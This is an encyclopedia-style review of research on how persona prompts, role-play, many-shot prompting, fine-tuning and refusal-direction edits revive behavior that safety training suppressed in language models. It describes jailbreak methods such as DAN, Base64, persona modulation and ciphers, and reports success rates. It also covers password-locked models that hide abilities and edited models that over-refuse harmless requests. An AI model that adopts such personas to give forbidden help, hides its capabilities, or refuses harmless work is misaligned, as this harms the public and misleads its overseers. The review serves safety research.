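# Persona prompts, role-play and many-shot context as revivers of suppressed behavior in language models

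## How a language model acquires a default character

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies turn these networks into chat assistants by training them further to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Users have found many prompts that bring back behavior this training should have stopped, and researchers have studied two kinds in particular. A persona prompt tells the model to speak as another character, such as a villain in a story. Many-shot prompting fills the model's input with tens or hundreds of examples of the unwanted behavior. Researchers disagree about why either works. The prompt may draw out something that training left in place, or it may supply something new. One conjecture, the Waluigi effect, is that training a model toward a property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. Any explanation depends on how the model acquired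 a default character.

### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network, much of it from the public internet. They adjust the weights (the billions of numbers that fix how the network responds) so that it better predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Researchers call a network at this stage a base model.

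The tokens so far are the context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in at once. In the early 2020s, a window held a few thousand tokens. Some later models take a million or more, which makes prompts with hundreds of examples possible.

Pretraining text comes from many authors, and predicting the next line of a forum quarrel, for example, requires knowing something about who is quarrelling. Several researchers therefore think that next-token prediction teaches a network to model speakers as well as sentences. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends still has one persona, since persona and situation together predict what that person writes. A model's persona, also called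 its character or, on forums, a simulacrum, is a stable pattern of traits and conduct that its text displays.

### From predictor to Assistant

A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. On the web, a question may come before an answer, a joke or more questions, and the model reproduces that variety.

The simplest remedy changes the context and leaves the weights as they are. A developer formats the input as a transcript between a human and a character labelled "Assistant", puts some sample exchanges at the top, and has the network continue from the Assistant's next turn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, mentions a 2021 version whose prompt contained fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant. The network picks up the Assistant's behavior from these examples through in-context learning, which Shanahan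 and colleagues describe as the ability to "carry on in the same vein". Each example, a request with its answer, is called a shot. A long run of bad examples may produce a different sort of character in the same way.

An Assistant character created by prompting alone breaks down easily, so developers also change the model's weights. Safety training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, done after pretraining, that make a model helpful and make it refuse harmful requests. (Much of the literature uses the broader term "post-training.") Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write dialogues that show the Assistant behaving as intended. The model learns to predict the Assistant's turns, just as it learned to predict web text in pretraining. In some dialogues the Assistant refuses a harmful request, which makes refusal the likely continuation of such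 requests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model on its own output. The model writes several replies to a request, human raters (or, in some systems, another language model) choose the better ones, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Developers adjust the main model's weights to make replies with high predicted ratings more probable and replies with low ones less probable. For example, a reply that explains how to poison someone gets a low rating and becomes less probable, while a polite refusal becomes more probable.

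Training makes a model refuse by shifting the probabilities of its replies. A forbidden behavior has been removed if the network can no longer produce it, and suppressed if the network still can but very rarely does. The training procedure alone does not determine which has happened. Training also produces the Assistant persona, the default character of a chat model, which has a steady tone, some beliefs about itself and a set of things it will not do. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a forum essay, describes the model as changing from predicting whichever process wrote the preceding text to settling into "consistent persona basins", as water settles into low ground.

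### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training should have prevented. Jailbreaks are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. This rate depends on the list of requests, the number of tries per request, and who or what judges an answer harmful, so rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly.

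The measured rate can also miss large increases in rare behavior. Suppose a model gives the forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a longer prompt raises this to once in 100. The behavior is now ten times as likely, but a test of twenty attempts would most likely record no forbidden answers with either prompt.

Researchers can measure such changes with negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a response, $-\ln p$. A probability of 1 in 1,000 gives about 6.9, one half gives about 0.69, and certainty gives 0, so a lower value means a more likely response. Every tenfold rise in probability lowers the value by about 2.3. The model doesn't have to produce the response, because researchers can place it after the prompt and read off the probability that the network gives to each of its tokens. The probability of the whole response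 is the product of these, so its negative log-likelihood is the sum of the values for each token. For example, ten tokens with a probability of one half each contribute 0.69, for a total of 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 1,024. Pretraining minimises this same quantity over the tokens of its corpus. However, the measure covers only one fixed wording, and a model can comply in other words.

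### Many characters, one of them selected

One view is that safety training gives a model a default character without removing the others. In September 2022 a writer under the pseudonym janus argued that models like GPT are simulators, rather than agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, a summary for lay readers, applies the idea to ChatGPT, describing it as GPT simulating a helpful, harmless and honest Assistant.

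In Shanahan and colleagues' academic version of the idea, the simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure and a user interface, and the simulacra are the characters that exist only while it runs. They compare a dialogue agent to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user has the model generate the final "reveal" a second time, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, they argue, the context at any point is compatible with many characters, and each new line rules some out. The opening description of the Assistant is short, and later conversation can extend or overwrite it, so a user can lead the agent, deliberately or not, into a part its designers never intended. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some users and professed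 love to others.

On this reading, a successful jailbreak shows that the base model can support nasty characters, but it does not reveal a hidden self, because there is none. Shanahan and colleagues confined this argument to base models, though. They say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects the metaphor, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. The models that people jailbreak have all had such training, so the twenty-questions analogy alone cannot show whether a jailbreak reveals a hidden self.

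*The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues, extends the idea to trained assistants and formalizes it in Bayesian terms. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the Assistant, which may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training episode is then evidence about which hypothesis is right. If the Assistant gives reply *y* to input *x* in training, hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and those that predicted the opposite lose it. The updated weights, called the posterior, are still a distribution, and the context of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way, as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in the transcript complies with everything.

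"Selection" is a loose word for the process. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a version in which training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and the Assistant's values come from whatever those fragments contain. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, or that training teaches no new skills.

The best-known evidence that training selects a kind of character is emergent misalignment. In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to express wishes to harm humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The theory explains this by noting that someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways too. A commenter on the post *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result,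 since most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. A co-author replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness, and that the relevant comparison is with the model before fine-tuning. This is a good answer for this experiment, but the commenter is still right to ask for predictions made in advance. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a clean test. Researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant, and found that the characters' traits could still transfer to the Assistant.

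### The rival view, and what each predicts

The other answer is that training reshapes the whole network into one new agent, and the characters it could simulate before no longer matter. In the scenario *AI 2027*, alignment training hard-codes the inputs that once told the network which author to simulate, and further training for long tasks distorts that fixed identity until it is unrecognizable. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a forum post, accepts that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection but argues that this description fails under strong reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, human-like or not. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, another post (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that circuits that predict human writers fire less on reasoning cleverer than any in the training corpus, and that because reward favors such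 reasoning, training weakens those circuits in favor of new ones. A reply to the post objects that this argument confuses the network with the persona it produces.

The two views predict different effects when the prompt changes. Suppose a user casts a chat model as a ruthless criminal. If training selected a character, the prompt is evidence about who is speaking, and enough evidence should produce a different character with a whole set of traits, including some the prompt never mentioned. Accumulating examples in the prompt should have the same effect. If training made a single agent, the prompt changes the task but not the speaker. The model should play the criminal much as it writes a sonnet, and refuse in the role whatever it refuses outside it. A successful jailbreak would be a mistake by that agent and should not spread to unrelated topics, and persona prompts should become less effective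 as models receive more reinforcement learning.

Marks and colleagues report evidence for and against the selection view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the code of a notebook file, as a base model might. Training that had remade the whole network should have changed this behavior more. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a human flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The text breaks off in the human's turn, before the result. The model continued with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the trained model kept favoring the outcome its Assistant would prefer, while its base model stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant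 was not writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, which would reconcile this result with the selection view but make that view harder to refute. They also cite a comparison of internal features before and after training, in which under 1% were specific to the trained model. Such features often concern refusal, which would fit a network that already had its characters before this training and gained some of its refusal behavior from it.

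Marks and colleagues expect larger training runs to leave more room for agency outside any persona, although their intuition is that their model did not get worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

Researchers also disagree about whether "role-play" is the right word for the default character. Dung and Thormann (2026) warn that researchers use the term in different and potentially contradictory ways. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, holds that Claude does not play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model, asks in return what the same network is doing when it fills in John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that, even if one network can produce both characters, the default character fits its surroundings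 in a way that a borrowed one does not. A model speaking as Kennedy knows every common programming language, which Kennedy did not, and its surroundings soon contradict the part, whereas a model speaking as the Assistant finds users, files and code interpreters where an Assistant would expect them.

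## Suppressed or removed: what each claim says

A base model may usually give usable help when someone asks how to commit a burglary, while the safety-trained model almost never does. This can happen whether training selects a character or builds a new agent. Training has suppressed the behavior if the network keeps the knowledge and skills it needs but seldom uses them for that purpose. Training has removed the behavior if it destroyed some of that knowledge or skill. If the base model never had the ability, training had nothing to suppress or remove.

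Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make a trained model forget something, use "removal" and "suppression" a little differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) sorts methods by what they act on. Removal methods aim to eliminate the influence of certain training data on a model's parameters, and suppression methods target its outputs. In the debate over jailbreaks, the words describe results instead, so safety training may only suppress a behavior even though it changes the parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that true removal often requires changing every parameter and that full, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

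*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a more practical test. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks for a professional translator's work is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. The paper applies this test only to prompts, but it is also worth asking how much of the returning behavior fine-tuning or direct edits to a network could have supplied.

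If training only suppressed a behavior, a prompt that contains none of the forbidden material may bring it back. Fine-tuning on a few examples should bring back far more of the behavior than the examples contain, and a small edit to the network's internals should also revive it. If training removed the behavior, such prompts and edits should fail, and fine-tuning should need roughly as many examples as it would in a model that had never learned the behavior. A model that never learned the behavior would give the same results, so telling these two cases apart requires the base model or the training history.

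### Refusal as an internal direction

The clearest evidence from editing a model's internals concerns refusal. A network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the averages of these numbers on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The difference between the two averages defines a direction in the space of the network's internal states. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but when the researchers erased this direction, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

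This favors suppression because the researchers computed the direction from instructions alone, so the content of the harmful answers must have come from the network. The edit also barely changed general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%. Preliminary experiments suggested that forbidden answers can return without a change in the models' chat personality.

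On 159 harmful requests, the edit raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B's rate rose from 0% to only 22.6% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), but reached 79.9% without it. Llama-2 evidently had another way of refusing. Arditi and colleagues called the work an existence proof and said the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

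Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a network represents a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. In its experiments, leaving out the formatting tokens that normally follow a user's instruction cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

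Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced when these representations form in OLMo-3, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content formed in pretraining, and later training rotated it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the moral judgment score (0.73 against 0.75). In OLMo-3, at least, training added refusal without removing the model's understanding of moral content.

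*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of small models, found no single direction, layer or attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) whose removal stopped refusal. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models. After edits based on refusal directions, the difference in remaining refusal between the older and newer model ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 37, and only the rise for OLMo clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The 2024 finding therefore still describes many open models, but not all of them, and one direction often doesn't account for all of a model's refusal.

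A block spread over five dimensions still suppresses a behavior rather than removing it. Resistance to erasing the block doesn't show removal either. Young cites a defense that trained Llama-3 8B to withstand the erasure of its refusal direction, which cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. This training strengthens the block but may leave the knowledge behind it untouched.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

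Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning affects an ability in networks small enough to analyze in detail. In one experiment they pretrained a network chiefly to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s was usually or always one more than the number of *a*s, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a*s and adding one. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the network went back to counting *a*s and got worse at counting *b*s. They call the small added part a wrapper. The result depended on a low learning rate, which means each training step moves the weights only slightly. At a higher rate, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

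Their second test is closer to safety training. They trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. Then they fine-tuned the models again to bring twists back. As a control, they gave the same final training to a model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Before that training, one version of the fine-tuned model and the control both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

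Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on a few stories, and some fluctuate erratically. The training loss, a negative log-likelihood, is steadier evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls. This faster relearning is good evidence that the ability had survived, at least in toy models like these. Studies of larger models support the same conclusion. Young's review cites one in which direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on preferred and rejected answers, left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it.

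### Safety training a few tokens deep

Safety training can also be thin along the length of an answer. Since token probabilities multiply, the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ splits into a factor for its first token and a factor for the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from one half to one in 10,000, the full answer can become 5,000 times rarer even though the rest of it is as likely as before once that token is in place.

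Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat models of the time came close to this pattern. They ran harmful answers through the chat and base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, and the two versions' token predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When they made the Llama-2 chat model start its answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the attack success rate was 42.1%, and with forty tokens it was 57.0%. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". So the base model had already learned how to continue a refusal, and safety training mainly had to make the opening likely.

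Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful requests with answers, and six steps raised the share of harmful responses to 330 other requests from 1.5% to 87.9%. Because the examples contained harmful answers, this test separates suppression from removal less cleanly than erasing a direction does. Still, 100 examples can hardly have supplied the content of the answers to 330 other requests.

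Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. Fixing the first forty tokens of the model's answer now succeeded only 4.5% of the time. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the model, so the new training had deepened the suppression without removing the harmful behavior.

Later papers explain the pattern and try to train it away. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a learning signal too weak to change the later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the signal is weak because, once a refusal has begun, its later tokens follow almost automatically and leave little for training to correct. It also argues that the vulnerability extends past the opening of an answer, since harmful text inserted midway can also lead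 the model to continue it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), by contrast, the model's internal signs of recognizing harm became easier to detect as a harmful answer grew longer.

Some newer methods reach further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found a sustained change throughout the answers of reasoning models. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in general.

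### Hard cases

A password-locked model is built with a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Under the definitions above, the ability is suppressed even if an auditor never guesses the password. Fine-tuning revealed the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on problems from one domain often unlocked others, even ones locked with different passwords.

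Fine-tuning had installed these locks, so it might also remove them unusually easily. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained toy models that were locked from the start, and unlocking those took two to four times as much data. The speed of relearning reflects how firmly training has locked an ability as well as whether the ability exists.

A model may also refuse a task it could never do, as when a small model declines to write a working computer virus. If an edit stops the refusal, the model will produce something, and a judge that checks only for compliance may count it as a successful attack. The edit restored the willingness to try, which training had suppressed, but the model never had the skill. Young cites a case in which such an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on the security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another case, edited code models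 agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but model size limited how often they succeeded.

Most chat models will write a villain's speech when a user asks for one. If training never made such speeches rare, writing one does not revive suppressed behavior, however nasty the speech sounds. It might if the villain explained in usable detail how to commit a crime that the model otherwise refuses to discuss. Before anyone can test whether a behavior came back, they have to specify whether training reduced the menacing tone or the usable instructions.

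### What one successful jailbreak proves

A successful jailbreak proves that the model can produce the output. This is a weak claim, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so sampling could in principle produce any text. Success within a few attempts also shows that the output is not extremely rare under that prompt, but it doesn't show where the output came from. If a user pastes a banned pamphlet into the prompt and the model summarizes it, a judge may mark the summary as harmful even though the content came from the user. In other cases, the base model was no more likely than the trained model to produce the output, so there was no drop for suppression to explain.

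To show that a behavior was suppressed, a researcher needs to know that it was more common before training and that the prompt did not supply it. It also helps to run the same intervention on a model that never had the behavior. If that model shows the behavior just as readily, the intervention may be teaching it rather than reviving it. Of the experiments above, only those of Jain and colleagues include such a control. Failed jailbreaks do not prove removal either because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried.

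## Role-play and persona prompts

A persona prompt tells a model to speak or act as a character other than the Assistant. Harmful answers sometimes follow, and the prompt usually contains little or none of the knowledge in them, so that knowledge must have been in the network already.

A persona jailbreak can leave a harmful request in plain sight and change who is supposed to answer it. A disguised request instead hides its harmful part, for example in a code or behind a claim of academic interest. Persona prompts are also easy to confuse with style instructions and requests for fiction. An instruction such as "use short sentences" changes how the Assistant writes, but the Assistant is still speaking. When a novelist asks for a burglar's monologue, the Assistant remains the author of the fiction, which developers usually permit.

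These kinds overlap, and many jailbreaks combine a character with a disguise. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, mapped thousands of shared prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also have the model play a character. A filter based only on a prompt's topic would have trouble separating them.

### Why a character gets past a refusal

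In the most widely cited explanation, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails because of competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. A single reply satisfies all three aims on most requests, but a persona prompt can make them conflict, since a refusal would break detailed instructions and be an unlikely line for the character. Wei and colleagues give the example of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a character that ChatGPT users described as free of the usual rules. The prompt's many instructions for playing DAN exploit the model's training to follow instructions. The prompt also requires replies that open with the character's name, which exploits pretraining because the text after a character's name is usually that character's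 speech.

How an answer opens matters because, as Qi and colleagues found, safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the opening on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered 22% of them when the prompt required it to begin with cheerful agreement, and 6% when it had to begin with a plain greeting.

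Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no requests in that form, and it answered 34% of the encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, usually failed to understand them, so this vulnerability appeared only as models became more capable. Something similar may apply to characters, since pretraining text is full of novels, scripts and games, while any set of refusal examples can cover only some of the characters a user might invent.

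Training a model against role-play prompts can leave it open to other attacks, as the results for Claude v1.3 suggest. One popular role-play prompt got on-topic answers to 75% of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and to none from Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. Under such prompts, Claude refused even a harmless control question. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested worked on Claude.

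Where the character description is placed also matters. GPT-4 answered none of the requests when a prompt casting it as an evil confidant was sent as a user message, but it answered 53% when the same prompt was used as the system prompt. This fits the competing-objectives explanation if training taught GPT-4 to give the system prompt more weight, which seems likely.

The explanation based on two failure modes remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because they had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 and Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation prominent but says the specific reasons for these failures are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two modes, and tests mismatched generalization by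 combining attacks that a model resists individually.

The competing objectives explanation also doesn't require the model to contain many characters, since a single agent that weighs obedience against caution could fail in the same way. The persona selection view also predicts that a character will bring along traits the prompt never mentions, and some of the early experiments are relevant to this prediction.

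### DAN and the early measurements

The first DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Users copied it, rewrote it when it stopped working, and posted new versions, some of which gave the character points and took them away when it refused. Some forum writers interpreted DAN as a waluigi, the Assistant's opposite. Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Many relied on role-play, often mixed with other tricks such as false claims about the model's settings.

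They then tested 55 of these prompts on six models, with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbade the models to answer. An attempt succeeded only if the response answered the question. If a user asked how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model only explained what a botnet is, the attempt failed.

On GPT-3.5, average success was 41.0% without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. This average understates the effect, because the model already answered many of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak, including 96.7% of those on political lobbying. On illegal activity, where it had usually refused, success rose from 5.3% to 51.7%, and one prompt reached 100%. The prompts lowered the rate on political lobbying. One character, whose role was to satisfy men's desires, declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose. This refusal is consistent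 with the model playing a particular character, but not with a jailbreak that simply turned refusals off.

Dolly, an open model that had not gone through RLHF, answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak and 87.0% with one. One would expect such a small difference if jailbreak prompts undo suppression, because no training had made the answers rare in Dolly. But Dolly was much smaller than GPT-3.5, so its results can't establish what GPT-3.5 would have done before its safety training.

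OpenAI eventually blocked most of these prompts. Their average success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 67.1% for the June 2023 version to 10.3% for the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspected a new safeguard that recognized the prompts themselves. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the safeguard evidently relied more on the prompts' wording than on the behavior they requested.

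Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, studied offensive language instead of forbidden answers. They used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT one of 90 personas, including dictators, journalists and simple types such as "a bad person", and asked it to comment on countries, religions, professions and other subjects. They scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API and kept the highest score from five attempts. These highest scores averaged 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". The probability that ChatGPT responded at all to requests for toxic remarks rose from 0.13 without a persona to 0.96 for "a bad person".

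Most of these requests asked for something negative, so the persona reduced the model's resistance to insulting people more than it created a tendency to insult them. In a second test, ChatGPT completed unfinished sentences from the web, and the persona "a bad person" still raised average toxicity from 0.09 to 0.42. The scores also depended on which real person the prompt named. Dictators averaged 0.40 on the first test and businesspeople 0.15, although the prompt said only to copy the person's style and words. The differences must have come from what the model had learned about these people, which is some evidence that a persona prompt brings in a whole character.

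*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) tests persona modulation, which steers a model into a personality that is likely to comply with a harmful request. For each of 43 kinds of harm, GPT-4 invented five such personas and wrote prompts to make a model adopt them. The researchers ran these prompts on GPT-4 itself, then ran them unchanged on Claude 2 and Vicuna, an open model. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.0% in Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.9% in Vicuna.

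GPT-4 again judged, yes or no, whether each reply contained harmful content of the relevant kind. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of its "yes" verdicts were correct, but it missed about a third of the harmful answers. Shah and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

The reported 185-fold increase in GPT-4 is less certain than the rate itself. The baseline of 0.23% represents two harmful answers out of 860, and two more would have halved the ratio. Some of the questions were also mild without the persona prompt. One asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, and the persona prompt made the speaker an aggressive propagandist. The model's ordinary answer might be harmless because the question doesn't ask for anything harmful. Some of the increase may therefore come from what the prompt specified rather than from behavior that training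 had suppressed.

### Persona prompts in 2025 and 2026

Models now differ widely in how well they resist persona prompts. *PersonaHate* (2026), a project that generates hateful text for research on hate speech, sent 3,400 direct requests and 3,400 persona prompts to each of three commercial models. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of the direct requests but only 29.5% of the persona prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 100% and 79.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku 100% and 87.7%. A program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have counted a reply that avoided the request in other words as compliance. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026.

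Small open models can differ in their vulnerability to DAN-style prompts even within one family. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used questions and DAN-style prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. The chat version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of direct requests and 61.5% of requests wrapped in these prompts. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the figures were 2.1% and 7.2%. Testing only direct requests would have made the two models look about equally safe.

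For frontier models, the evidence on persona prompts is less direct. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) groups attacks by method, not by whether they use a character. It counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges called the response harmful. The most successful method, an automated search that keeps revising its attack based on the model's replies, worked in roughly 5% to 9% of attempts. Single persuasive messages worked in 3.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. Fixed templates, the closest match to a copied DAN prompt, were tested only against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and were the least successful method against both.

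These are rates per attempt, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder than others, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed even when the rate per attempt is low.

Skilled attackers also seem to rely more on disguising requests than on role-play. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including teams at the UK and US government AI safety institutes. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. The other nine used techniques including role-play, hidden instructions and strings of characters optimized to defeat refusals.

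Resistance can also fade after release, because users and companies often fine-tune open models for their own purposes. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models on harmless material, such as school mathematics problems, and then attacked them with five kinds of prompt, including DAN and role-play. Llama-3.1 8B became increasingly vulnerable to DAN during long training with two common methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Methods that constrained the training more tightly slowed this increase, but the difference appeared mainly in the longest runs. For models trained on the mathematics data, the attack success rate averaged over all training lengths and attacks was 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, lower than with several of the supposedly safer methods.

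The DPO data included unsafe responses as examples of what to avoid, but supervised fine-tuning used only the harmless material. Supervised fine-tuning therefore cannot have taught the model the harmful answers that the DAN prompts then drew out. This is more evidence that safety training had suppressed the behavior without removing it.

### Playing a part and giving help

One could object that none of this shows a model abandoning its training. Developers train models to follow instructions and generally allow fiction, so a model that speaks as a villain when a user asks for one is still following its training, much as an actor can play a murderer without becoming violent.

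The objection holds for menacing dialogue in fiction, but not when a character's lines give the reader usable help that the model would otherwise withhold. A burglar can follow working instructions for disabling an alarm no matter who speaks them in the text.

Shen and colleagues' results are the best evidence of such help, because they counted only responses that answered the question. Their data also show that an ugly tone and usable help do not always occur together. Of the replies to the original DAN prompt and its close variants, 0.01% were toxic, compared with over 22% of the replies to a group of prompts that demanded profanity. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand as on-topic or not and did not score their quality, although they report that the answers often seemed informative and accurate. Deshpande and colleagues measured only tone, so their study provides no evidence about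 help with crimes.

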